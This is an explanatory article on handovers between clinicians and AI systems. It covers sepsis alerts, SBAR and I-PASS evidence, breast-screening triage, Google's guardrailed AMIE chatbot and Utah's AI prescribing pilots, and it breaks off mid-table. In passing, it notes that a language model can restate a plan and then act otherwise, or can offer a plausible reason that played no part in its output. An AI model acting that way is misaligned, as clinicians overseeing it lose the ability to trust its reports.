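# Handover and communication between clinicians and AI systems

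## What is a handover between a clinician and an AI system?

A handover in health care ("handoff" in American sources) is the transfer of information about a patient, together with authority and responsibility for some part of the care, from one party to another. Usually both parties are clinicians, such as a nurse finishing a day shift and the nurse taking over for the night. Hospitals and clinics now also use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that monitor vital signs, draft clinical notes, coordinate referrals or, in newer designs, adjust treatment on their own. These systems pass patients and unfinished work to clinicians and receive work from them.

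For example, software on a surgical ward might check a patient's laboratory results and vital signs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and show a nurse the message "Sepsis detected--severity score 20". In *Artificial intelligence systems for complex decision-making in acute care medicine*, Lynn (2019) made up this message as an example of inadequate communication. The nurse now knows that the software has classified the patient as septic and attached a number to the result, but not which measurements led to it, whether they are worsening fast or have drifted since the operation, or whether treatment has had any effect.

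It is also unclear what the nurse is now responsible for. The hospital may expect the nurse to call a doctor or to start a treatment protocol. A doctor may have received the same message and be on the way, or may be assuming that the nurse is dealing with it.

### Information, authority and responsibility

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) defines handover with the same three components in *Tool: Handoff*, part of its training material for clinical teams. Information includes how certain the diagnosis is, how the patient has responded to treatment, what has changed recently and what to do if things go wrong. Authority is the right to decide and act. Responsibility is the duty to see that the next step happens, and to answer for it. AHRQ says that confusion about who is responsible, and about exactly when authority passes, is a major contributor to medical error.

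AHRQ also has a rule that the sender stays responsible until the receiver has acknowledged the handover. This matters most when the handover is electronic. Acknowledgement here means a reply showing that a named person has received the handover and accepts the next step. The rule suits human senders because a doctor who hears nothing back can telephone again and remains in charge of the patient meanwhile. An AI system can repeat an alarm, but it cannot be answerable for the patient while it waits. Some person or department therefore has to hold the responsibility until a clinician replies, and the hospital has to decide in advance who that is.

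The three components are often not transferred together. Research that predates clinical AI shows that information can arrive without anyone taking on the work that follows from it. *Timely follow-up of abnormal diagnostic imaging test results in an outpatient setting* (2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about critical imaging results at a US Veterans Affairs facility. Clinicians left 217 of them unopened for two weeks. Timely follow-up was missing for 7.3% of the opened alerts and 9.7% of the unopened ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Alerts that went to more than one clinician had about twice the odds of going without timely follow-up. Each recipient may have assumed another would act, although the figures cannot establish the reason.

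The tracking software in that study counted an alert as acknowledged once someone opened it. That is a much weaker test than AHRQ's, but many computer systems can't record anything stronger. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which draws on Veterans Affairs investigations of delayed diagnoses, describes a clinician who received a note asking for a correction to an order and signed off on the note without making the correction. In another case, biopsy results were sent to a clinician on maternity leave, and no one received them.

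A clinician can also be given responsibility without the authority to act on it. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert may be unable to prescribe the antibiotics the patient needs, and then has to find someone who can. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, based on interviews with 22 nurses and senior doctors at three English hospital organisations, describes a partial solution at one of them, where the alert's dialogue box differs depending on whether the person logged in can prescribe.

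Clinicians who hand a task to an AI system tend to expect to remain responsible for it. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about "agentic" AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps of work on their own. One physician accepted that staff could delegate a task but added that "in the end we are still responsible for what happens". The nurses described this responsibility in more practical terms, saying they would be the ones to notice a mistake, step in and face the patient. The interviewees had volunteered, and they were mostly describing what they expected, since few such systems were in routine use. *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing*, a review of the concept, cites other research in which nurses were generally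 uncertain who bears ultimate responsibility when an AI system takes part in a decision, although the American Nurses Association holds that the nurse does.

### Forms of handover

Delegation is the transfer of a task from a clinician or an institution to an AI system, with limits on what the system may do alone. A ward doctor might ask an AI system to book a follow-up visit within two weeks of a patient's discharge, and allow it to choose the clinic and the time but not to alter the medication. Along with this limited authority, the doctor has to give the system enough information to do the task. If nobody has recorded that the patient has dialysis on Tuesdays, the system may well book a Tuesday. People interviewed by Mache and colleagues generally thought delegation feasible for administrative work such as scheduling and documentation, but had more doubts about clinical work involving risk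 or judgement.

In an escalation, which runs the other way, an AI system passes a case to a clinician because it needs human judgement or action. The sepsis alert is one example. Another would be a messaging assistant that handles repeat prescription requests at a general practice. A patient mentions in her message that she has had chest pain since the morning, and the system moves the message to the duty doctor's urgent list. The sepsis software was only monitoring the patient, who remained in the nurses' care throughout. But the messaging assistant was dealing with the patient itself, so if the duty doctor does not look at the list, nobody is dealing with her. Such a system needs a fallback, meaning an action it takes when nobody answers or when it can no longer perform the task. It might call a second doctor or tell the patient to ring the emergency services.

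In a third form of handover, an AI system writes a document and a clinician receives it. The most common example is the ambient scribe, software that drafts the clinical note from a consultation. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has opened an investigation into the use of these tools in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that the software captures the conversation, transcribes it and generates structured documentation from the text. The doctor then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. This is called having a clinician in the loop, which means that a clinician must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. The handover is easy to overlook because no alarm sounds and the patient has not moved. But the doctor who signs the draft takes responsibility for sentences they did not write, and the next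 clinician to open the record will treat those sentences as the doctor's own.

AI-written text can also reach a clinician who was not present when the patient gave the information. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and produces text. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is evidence against widespread copying of the chatbot's text, though some physicians may still have copied it.

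In a takeover, a person resumes a task that an automated system was performing. Suppose a radiology department uses software to put urgent chest X-rays at the top of the reading list, and the software stops mid-morning. A radiologist goes back to ordering the list by hand. To do that safely, the radiologist needs to know when the software stopped and which images it had already examined, but a crashed system may be unable to provide this information. A takeover can also follow an escalation, in which a system that is still running reaches the limit of what it can do and sends a request for help. The clinician is then more likely to take over safely because the system can still report what it has done.

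### The standard of a human handover

In 2019 two publications treated the transfer of care from an AI system to a clinician as a handover. Lynn started from the premise that any action that moves care from one caregiver to another is a handover, even when a computer makes the diagnosis and a human will deliver the treatment. A physician who hands over a patient already has to explain the patterns in the data, the diagnoses under consideration, and the state of each treatment and the reasons for it. Lynn concluded that an AI system should meet at least the same standard.

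The sepsis message fails by that measure. A human expert who had detected the sepsis would describe how the laboratory values and vital signs had changed in relation to one another, which were deteriorating quickly, and how the overall pattern had changed since a treatment or an operation. In one common pattern, neutrophils (a type of white blood cell), platelets and bicarbonate fall while immature white cells and lactate rise. A score of 20 includes none of this. If the patient then worsens under care that the software has directed, the physician who steps in cannot tell which part of the reasoning was wrong. Lynn called this a blind handover. The problem is worse because days can pass before anyone sees that a treatment was wrong for the patient.

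Lynn's paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, but the English interviews give it some support. One emergency consultant described checking the observation chart after each alert to work out which readings had triggered it, and some participants wanted alerts to show this directly. Clinicians could at least look up the readings, because the alert was inside the electronic record. The reason for an alert is hardest to work out when the software has combined many measurements in a way that no chart displays. Lynn's standard of matching the average physician is also open to question, because it would leave plenty of room for harm. The paper cites the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, as attributing up to 60% of adverse events to communication errors, including errors in handovers between people.

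In *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2019) approached handover through the study of how people work with machines. They criticised developers for mostly testing AI systems against clinicians on narrow tasks, such as recognising a skin cancer, and seldom examining what happened when a system was introduced into a clinical service. Experience in other industries had shown that automation usually changes people's work rather than simply replacing them, and that some of the new work is supervising the automation and stepping in when it reaches its limits. They listed handover among the resulting problems, alongside over-reliance, loss of skill, situation awareness and effects on patients' contact with staff.

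The two papers disagree about how readily drivers can take over from self-driving cars. Lynn considered self-driving an easier case than medicine, because a driver sees at once when the car does something wrong and can intervene. Sujan and colleagues pointed to fatal Tesla crashes in 2016 and 2019 in which the drivers had not taken control from the autopilot, and to research suggesting that drivers may not have enough time to do so. They expected handover in medicine to be harder still. The crashes suggest that a person who has stopped paying attention may not act on a visible fault, and a fuller handover message would not solve that problem by itself.

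Sujan and colleagues considered more than the content of the handover message. An AI system must detect that it needs to hand over, and its designers must decide what it passes on, how and when. An early alarm may prove unnecessary, but waiting for more certainty may make the alarm too late to be useful, so at some point the system has to give up some accuracy to alert the clinician in time. The researchers asked, but did not settle, whether handover from AI needs its own equivalent of SBAR, a format in which clinicians give the situation, background, assessment and recommendation in that order.

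A later project called SAM, which worked on an autonomous infusion pump for intensive care, turned these points into guidance for designers. University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* sets out four things to decide: when to hand over, whom to hand over to, what to hand over and how. The 2019 list did not include the recipient, and the Veterans Affairs alerts show why it should be there. The designers of the sepsis software would have to choose how much deterioration triggers the message, whether it goes to the bedside nurse or a specialist team, which trends accompany the score, and whether it arrives as a symbol on a patient list or a phone call. These decisions depend on one another, because a nurse at the bedside can examine the patient within a minute and may need only a prompt, whereas a doctor in another building also needs the history.

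### Terms from research on automation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what the automation failed to flag, despite contrary evidence. Giving a drug because the software wrongly recommended it is an error of commission, and overlooking a dangerous interaction because no warning appeared is an error of omission. Expertise only partly protects against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the experiment does not directly show how large the drop would be in practice.

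Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians respond less to alerts after seeing many that needed no action. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert fatigue* cites a study of one hospital's adult intensive care units in which monitors produced 187 warnings per patient per day. A new AI alert adds to the existing ones, and a clinician may ignore it for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts this three-level definition from the engineer Mica Endsley. Each member of a team needs the awareness that their own responsibilities require, because it does not help the patient if only somebody else has the information. Sujan and colleagues describe a China Airlines flight in 1985 on which an engine failed and the autopilot compensated without alerting the crew. The pilots discovered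 the failure when they disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft rolled into a dive. An AI system can also lack situation awareness. If a nurse gives a drug and does not record it, the system calculates as though the patient had never received it.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A severity score of 20 has to be assigned a probability before anyone can judge its calibration. An accurate system can still be poorly calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs, most released in 2025, on 2,000 medical examination questions and asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Averaged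 over the six models, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for questions on skin disease and 14 for social and preventive medicine.

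## What do handovers between clinicians teach?

Physicians often hand over patients poorly, although Lynn's standard, that an AI system should do it at least as well as a physician does, assumes that they do it well. *Researchers provide new template for more effective handoffs* (2010) describes a study in which researchers interviewed interns (first-year doctors) on both sides of a shift change. In 60% of cases, the intern handing over did not convey the most important piece of information about the patient but believed they had.

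Hospitals have tried to fix this with set formats such as SBAR and the newer I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver.

### One patient, three versions

Mrs Cole is an invented patient. She is 71 and came into hospital yesterday with pneumonia. At eight in the evening the day doctor hands her over to the night doctor:

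> "Mrs Cole in bed 12 is the pneumonia from yesterday. She's on antibiotics, bit better this morning. Her potassium was low so I've sent another one. Her daughter's been in with lots of questions. She needed a bit more oxygen this afternoon but she's comfortable. Should be fine."

Most of the facts are there. But the one that matters most, her rising need for oxygen, comes near the end, between the daughter and the reassurance. A night doctor who hears about thirty patients in a row may remember Mrs Cole as the one who should be fine. In SBAR the same handover might go like this:

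- Situation: Mrs Cole in bed 12 needs four litres of oxygen a minute, up from two this morning.
- Background: She is 71 and has had a day of intravenous antibiotics for pneumonia. Her potassium was low this morning.
- Assessment: I think the pneumonia is getting worse.
- Recommendation: Please examine her at nine and check the repeat potassium at ten.

Now the problem comes first. The assessment makes the day doctor commit to an opinion, which the night doctor can dispute, and the recommendation turns "I've sent another one" into a job with a time attached. SBAR works well for a phone call about one urgent problem. It has no heading for what to do if the plan fails, and none for the night doctor's reply. I-PASS has both:

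- Illness severity: She could get worse tonight.
- Patient summary: She is 71 and has had a day of intravenous antibiotics for pneumonia. Her oxygen has gone from two litres to four since this morning, and I think the pneumonia is getting worse. Her potassium was low.
- Action list: Examine her at nine. Check the repeat potassium at ten.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: If she needs more than six litres, take a blood gas and call intensive care, who already know about her.
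- Synthesis by the receiver: The night doctor repeats the plan (examine at nine, potassium at ten, intensive care above six litres) and asks whether Mrs Cole would want to go to intensive care.

The severity rating helps the night doctor decide whom to see first. The contingency plan helps when a nurse rings at three in the morning to say that Mrs Cole is on seven litres of oxygen. The night doctor can follow what the doctor who spent the day with her has already decided, instead of working out from the notes whether this was expected and whom to call. A contingency plan can also give someone authority to act in advance. In a worked example from AHRQ, two doctors go over standing orders that let the nurses increase a patient's oxygen without calling anyone.

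The synthesis reveals that Mrs Cole had talked about intensive care that morning, which the day doctor hadn't thought to mention. The synthesis is also the only part of the format that lets the sender find out what the receiver has understood. The interns in the 2010 report had no such check, and they were confident but wrong about what their receivers had understood.

### What the studies found

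The best-known evidence for I-PASS comes from its developers. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) introduced it on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, and reported the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted again over the same months a year after the first count. Research nurses searched medical records, orders and incident reports for anything that might have gone wrong. Two physicians, who did not know which period an incident came from, then decided whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the child.

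| Measure | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (harm caused by an error) by 30%. Handovers took no longer than before. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, but medication errors, the largest group, hardly changed. Errors clearly fell at six of the nine hospitals but not at the other three, even though handovers became more complete there too.

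A before-and-after study can't separate the new programme from whatever else changed in those hospitals over the same eighteen months. Other safety projects may have been under way, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were observing them. The nurses who searched for errors knew whether I-PASS had started, which could have affected how hard they looked. The rate of non-preventable harm stayed flat, which is some reassurance because a general change in patients or record-keeping would probably have changed that rate too. The study also compared the same months of the year, which accounted for trainee doctors getting better as the year goes on.

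The study also cannot show how much of the improvement a hospital would get from the mnemonic's five headings alone, because it tested them together with training and a publicity campaign. Trainees had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback, and the hospitals ran the campaign with posters and a logo.

In AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a rapid review for the US government, Shekelle, Motala and Lawson (2025) looked for studies that measured patient outcomes after handovers within a single hospital unit. They found 16 eligible articles. They had moderate certainty that the I-PASS handover format improves safety and low certainty that SBAR does. No other format had enough evidence to grade.

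The study designs alone earned I-PASS a rating of low. The reviewers raised it to moderate because there is a good theoretical case for structured handover, similar measures have worked in fields such as air travel, and the studies described their settings and methods well. They also noted that nearly all the evidence of benefit to patients came from I-PASS's developers.

Neither of the two randomised trials of I-PASS found a significant effect on patients' outcomes. In one of them, Jorro-Barón and colleagues introduced I-PASS at staggered dates in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. There were 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without I-PASS. The margin of error ran from about a quarter fewer events to a third more, so a modest benefit is still possible. Intensive care staff also already work carefully, which leaves less for a handover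 format to improve. The other trial measured outcomes such as length of stay, which might not change even if better handovers prevented some errors.

In an earlier systematic review of SBAR that AHRQ relied on, a third of the studies found no benefit. Another review found that training made staff follow the format much more faithfully in classrooms, but only slightly or moderately more so on real wards. A German trial gave intensive care doctors an extended version of SBAR on a tablet. During the comparison periods, the same tablets showed a checklist about things like insurance status, so that the device's novelty could not explain any difference. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions did not change.

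More recent work mostly follows the same pattern, in which communication improves more reliably than patients' outcomes. Ryan, Lynn and colleagues (2025), in *A Surgical Handover System for Patient Physiology and Safety*, had surgical teams at two Dublin hospitals discuss the sickest patients first, present each patient in a version of SBAR, and finish with a summary by the incoming team. The share of handover meetings that included a summary rose from 4% to 87%. The share of patients whose vital signs had improved a day later rose from 20.0% to 26.8%, but deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not change. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that written handovers were still better 18 months after training, but readmissions and complications had not changed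 significantly.

Two studies had better results. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* combined SBAR with an early warning score in an electronic system, and the share of patients with adverse events in nursing care fell from 11.2% to 4.7%. In a larger study that the I-PASS developers ran at 32 hospitals, adverse events fell by 47%, according to Harvard Medical School's *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half*. Like the 2014 study, both compared one period with another. By the time of the 32-hospital study, its two lead researchers had co-founded a company that sells I-PASS training and software, and both held shares in it.

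A hospital can therefore expect a structured format, with proper training, to make handovers more complete without adding much time. It is also likely to reduce errors, though this is less certain, and there is no good evidence that it reduces deaths. NHS Scotland's *Handover communication*, a clinical guideline, reaches a similar conclusion and still encourages structured tools.

### Shift changes in other industries

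People who argue for structured handover often point to industries where mistakes can kill. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) studied handovers in four such settings: NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They searched field notes from earlier research for evidence of 21 handover strategies and found 19 in at least one setting.

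The researchers never found people reading information back or giving it in the same order every time, the two strategies around which hospitals have built their formats. This doesn't show that the formats are wrong, because the original observers were studying other things and may have missed some read-backs, and the researchers did not test whether any strategy worked. Unlike many wards, the four workplaces had a display that showed the state of the whole system at a glance. An ambulance dispatcher did not need to list where every vehicle was, because the map showed it. The dispatcher mentioned only what the map had wrong or left out, such as a broken stretcher.

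In all four, the outgoing and incoming workers met face to face, and the incoming worker asked questions and raised topics. Over 16 shift changes, mission control staff asked 75 questions, eight of which were attempts to catch a mistake, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Patterson explains in Ohio State University's *Strategies could make for safer shift changes at hospitals* that this helps because someone who has worked on a problem for hours may have settled on one solution, and a newcomer can break that fixation.

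The incoming worker usually looked at the system before or during the conversation. Nuclear operators "walked the board", going along the control panels to check the readings and alarms for themselves. In mission control, the outgoing team also explained its position on decisions that might come up again. One team wanted to switch off a power unit with a hydraulic leak during the shuttle's return to Earth. Because the incoming controller knew why, he could defend that position if somebody questioned it.

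Everyone could also tell when responsibility had passed to the incoming worker. At the nuclear plants, the incoming operator took over the outgoing operator's seat. Incoming ambulance dispatchers plugged in their headsets, and one dispatcher said doing this too early was "almost insulting" to the person still in charge. If something critical was happening, the outgoing worker stayed until it was finished, which in one case at mission control took several hours. Mission control also scheduled an hour's overlap so the outgoing controller could watch the new one start work and correct any misunderstanding.

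### The case against the form

If much of a handover's value comes from conversation, a form may capture only the less important part. Patterson and Wears (2010), in *Patient handoffs*, reviewed about 400 articles and found that handovers serve seven purposes. Most of the literature treats them as a way to pass on information. But clinicians also use them to point out how a patient differs from the usual case, find mistakes in one another's thinking and transfer responsibility. Handovers also give colleagues contact with each other, help the wider team coordinate and teach newcomers how the unit does things.

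A checklist helps with the first of these more than with the rest. In *What is a handoff?*, a talk to anaesthesia safety specialists, Lane-Fall (2017) reports that Patterson and Wears advised against measures that treat a handover only as the transfer of information. Wears, an emergency physician, explained in an interview for *Researchers provide new template for more effective handoffs* that the researchers had set out to find the weak points in handovers and soon found cases where a handover had prevented a disaster. The incoming doctor might ask why nobody had considered a tear in the aorta. Sometimes the team had already ruled it out, and sometimes no one had thought of it.

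*Clinical Handover as Craft, Not Checklist* (Ambe, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is an opinion paper based on two years of fieldwork with a large emergency department. It describes handover as a skilled craft in which clinicians shape the patient's story for the person who has to act on it. A paramedic tells a triage nurse something different from what the doctor at the bedside will need. An experienced clinician can therefore leave out a heading and still give a safer handover than a colleague who fills in every one. In Regenstrief Institute's *Changes are needed in teaching medical residents how to communicate patient handoffs*, trainee doctors said in interviews that they changed their handover depending on who was taking over, which gives some support to the idea that clinicians shape handovers for the recipient.

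Ambe and colleagues accept that structure helps, particularly for beginners, but object when the form becomes the measure of a handover's quality. An auditor who has never worked in an emergency department can count missing items, and after an accident a missing item is easy to blame. They expect AI tools to make this worse if hospitals judge the tools by how tidy the records look, and would ask instead whether the tools help clinicians keep patients safe.

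The outcome data give some support to a standard format. Errors fell in the nine-hospital study after trainees started using one, and nobody has published comparable figures for leaving clinicians to their own judgement. The interns' misplaced confidence also counts against the craft view, because people who can't tell when their message has failed can't adapt it well. A format need not prescribe everything, and the I-PASS developers expect the patient summary to contain different information for an intensive care nurse than for an orthopaedic surgeon.

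But the same data don't show that the form itself caused the improvement. The I-PASS programme also included role play and feedback from experienced doctors who watched real handovers, which is close to what Ambe and colleagues recommend. At three hospitals, handovers became more complete without a clear fall in errors, which is a reason not to treat completeness as the goal. The evidence fits best with combining a short list of things that nobody may leave out, taught by people who know the work, with time for the receiver to ask questions.

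### Which lessons carry over to AI

Suppose now that monitoring software, rather than the day doctor, passes Mrs Cole to the night doctor at three in the morning.

Structure is the easiest lesson to apply to AI systems. Clinicians at the end of a shift are often tired and rushed, and they leave things out. Software can give the severity, summary and requested action in the same order every time. But a complete message looks equally convincing whether its assessment is right or wrong.

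Contingency plans carry over to software too, as long as somebody writes them. Software is well suited to applying a rule such as "above six litres, call intensive care", because it can check the oxygen flow every minute. But a program that only calculates the risk of deterioration can report that Mrs Cole's risk has gone up, not what to do about it. The night doctor then has no contingency plan, as with SBAR, and may not have a recommendation either. Either the day doctor has to enter a plan for her, or the hospital has to attach a standard one to the alert.

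Read-back can work in both directions. An AI system that receives a task can restate the task and its limits before starting, so that the clinician can correct any mistakes. When the system hands over a task, it can ask the night doctor to enter the next step, such as "going to examine her now", instead of treating an opened message as acknowledged, as the Veterans Affairs software did. Read-back from an AI system is weaker evidence of understanding than read-back from a colleague. A doctor who repeats a plan correctly and asks a sensible question about it has probably understood it, but a language model can restate the plan perfectly and then do something else.

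A clear moment of transfer matters even more with software, because there is no chair to sit down in or headset to plug in. Patterson and colleagues suggested that nurses could pass each other a pager or a card for each patient, so that anyone could see who was responsible. The computer equivalent would be a name beside Mrs Cole's on the ward list that changes only when the new person accepts. The handover can also overlap if the software is working normally, because it can keep monitoring her while the doctor gets up to speed.

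The chance to ask questions is harder to carry over to handovers from AI systems. Patterson and colleagues described wards where the outgoing nurse recorded a summary of each patient on audiotape for the next shift. Every nurse heard about every patient, which was useful, but the listeners could not ask questions. The researchers proposed that the outgoing and incoming nurses also meet briefly before the first one went home. AHRQ likewise advises that an electronic handover may work best when the two people also speak directly. A conventional AI alert cannot answer questions either, and with an AI sender there is no second person to speak to unless the hospital appoints one.

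A system built on a large language model can reply to questions, and its replies may be good enough for some of them. If the night doctor asks what Mrs Cole's oxygen flow was at noon, the doctor can easily check the answer against the record. But if the doctor asks why the system ruled out fluid on the lungs, the model may generate a convincing reason that played no part in how it reached its output, whereas a colleague can admit to not having thought of it.

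The receiver must also be willing to ask questions, because much of the benefit of bringing in someone new comes from their doubts about what the last person concluded. Automation bias makes people less likely to doubt a system's output, as it did for the radiologists reading mammograms, so a night doctor who would challenge a junior colleague may still accept a risk score without question.

Clinicians also take shared professional norms for granted when they hand over to each other. One surgeon can tell another that a patient had a standard gallbladder operation, and both will picture the same few days of recovery. The day doctor might say more to a night doctor who started on Monday than to one who has run the ward for years. Software can adjust a message to the role of the person logged in, as the sepsis alert did at one of the English hospital organisations. But it can't adjust for how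 much a particular doctor knows unless someone has given it that information.

Accountability does not carry over to AI systems at all. If the day doctor forgets to mention something important, colleagues will bring it up the next morning, which gives the doctor good reason to be more careful next time. Wears approved of a hospital policy under which the outgoing clinician rings back an hour later to check that nothing important was missed. Software could also send a reminder after an hour, but it could not take charge of Mrs Cole again if nobody had seen her.

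The evidence is also hard to apply to AI, because almost all the studies that AHRQ reviewed concerned one doctor handing over to another in a teaching hospital. A company that puts the five I-PASS headings on an AI message has copied the mnemonic but not the training, feedback or conversation that went with it. Its messages will probably be more complete, but the I-PASS studies cannot show whether clinicians who receive them make fewer errors.

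## How do clinicians hand tasks and information to an AI system?

A night doctor who takes over a patient's care receives the facts about the patient and the authority to act on them in one conversation. An AI system usually receives them separately. A hospital, company or regulator decides in advance what the system may do without asking, and that decision covers thousands of patients. The system then gets information about each patient from whatever records, images or questionnaires it can access. Often nobody is present during the transfer to notice if something important is missing.

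Clinicians who delegate a task to an AI system hand over both authority and information about the patient. This can go wrong if the system has more authority than its performance justifies, or if it has suitable authority but inaccurate information about the patient. Projects in breast screening, primary care and prescribing have set quite different limits on the system's authority.

### Choosing how many radiologists read a scan

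In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used software to decide whether the second reading was needed. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. Mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the software could not clear a woman on its own.

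In this arrangement, a single reader could miss a cancer that a second would have caught. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

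The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was much worse than standard reading, defined as an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. AI-supported reading narrowly passed, with a margin of error from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a summary from the trial's home institution, reports a 12% drop (82 cases against 93), but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

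The evidence on detection is firmer. In the MASAI trial, screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to earlier reports from the trial. The AI's marks on the images may explain some of the extra cancers found, because the trial tested the marks and the scoring together. The trial avoided most of the problems of passing on information, because the AI's task was to score an image and it was given that image.

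### Taking the history without giving advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's guardrailed AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot that interviews the patient by text, works out possible diagnoses, and drafts a clinical note, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. It is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or a recommendation specific to their case. A second AI component checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it, and can rewrite the reply up to three times.

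In every case, a physician later reads the note alongside the full transcript, edits the note as needed, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers were not allowed to give advice, and the reviewing physicians did not know who had done each interview.

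AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. After the physician's review, its leading diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewers approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases. The review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The comparison probably understates the clinicians' ability, because they had no training in this unusual way of working.

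The rule that AMIE must not give medical advice was hard to apply. Raters found no advice in 90% of its conversations and no definite advice in the rest. In one doubtful case, AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could be a recommendation or just part of taking a history. When three people labelled an earlier set of conversations for medical advice, they agreed only 80% of the time. A hospital that delegates "everything except advice" will need to define advice with examples.

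The physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in fewer than 7% of cases and made them worse in 22%, according to independent evaluators. Physicians did regularly correct details that AMIE had made up or got wrong. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician can catch such a mistake by reading the transcript. But the transcript doesn't contain answers to questions that AMIE never asked, and some reviewers wanted easier ways to contact the patient themselves.

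### Prescribing in Utah

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, asked health data scientists which intensive care tasks AI should perform. Most were content to automate monitoring fully, but nine in ten wanted a human to take the lead in prescribing. One predicted that AI tools would never be ready to prescribe without a human in the loop.

Utah is now testing prescription renewal by an AI system. A state office can set aside professional rules for a limited trial if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company Doctronic to use its AI system to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. A clinician must have written the original prescription. The system may renew about 190 listed medicines,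 but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The patient first proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system then checks the label against dispensing records from Surescripts, a network that pharmacies use. It asks the patient what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If everything fits, the system sends the renewal to the pharmacy. It sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription at a different dose, conflicting answers or signs of a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

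A reporter tried the AI prescription system for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The system would not renew a normally eligible medicine and transferred the reporter to a doctor by video. The reporter, who had recently refilled the prescription, turned down the new one.

Nolla Health's system goes further by issuing first prescriptions. Since 5 October 2026, adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne have been able to scan their face with the company's app and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses from eight topical medicines, such as creams and gels, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) explains. Severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding and certain other conditions are "hard stops", which block the prescription or send the patient to a physician.

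In both pilots, physicians check less as the numbers grow:

| Stage of review | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
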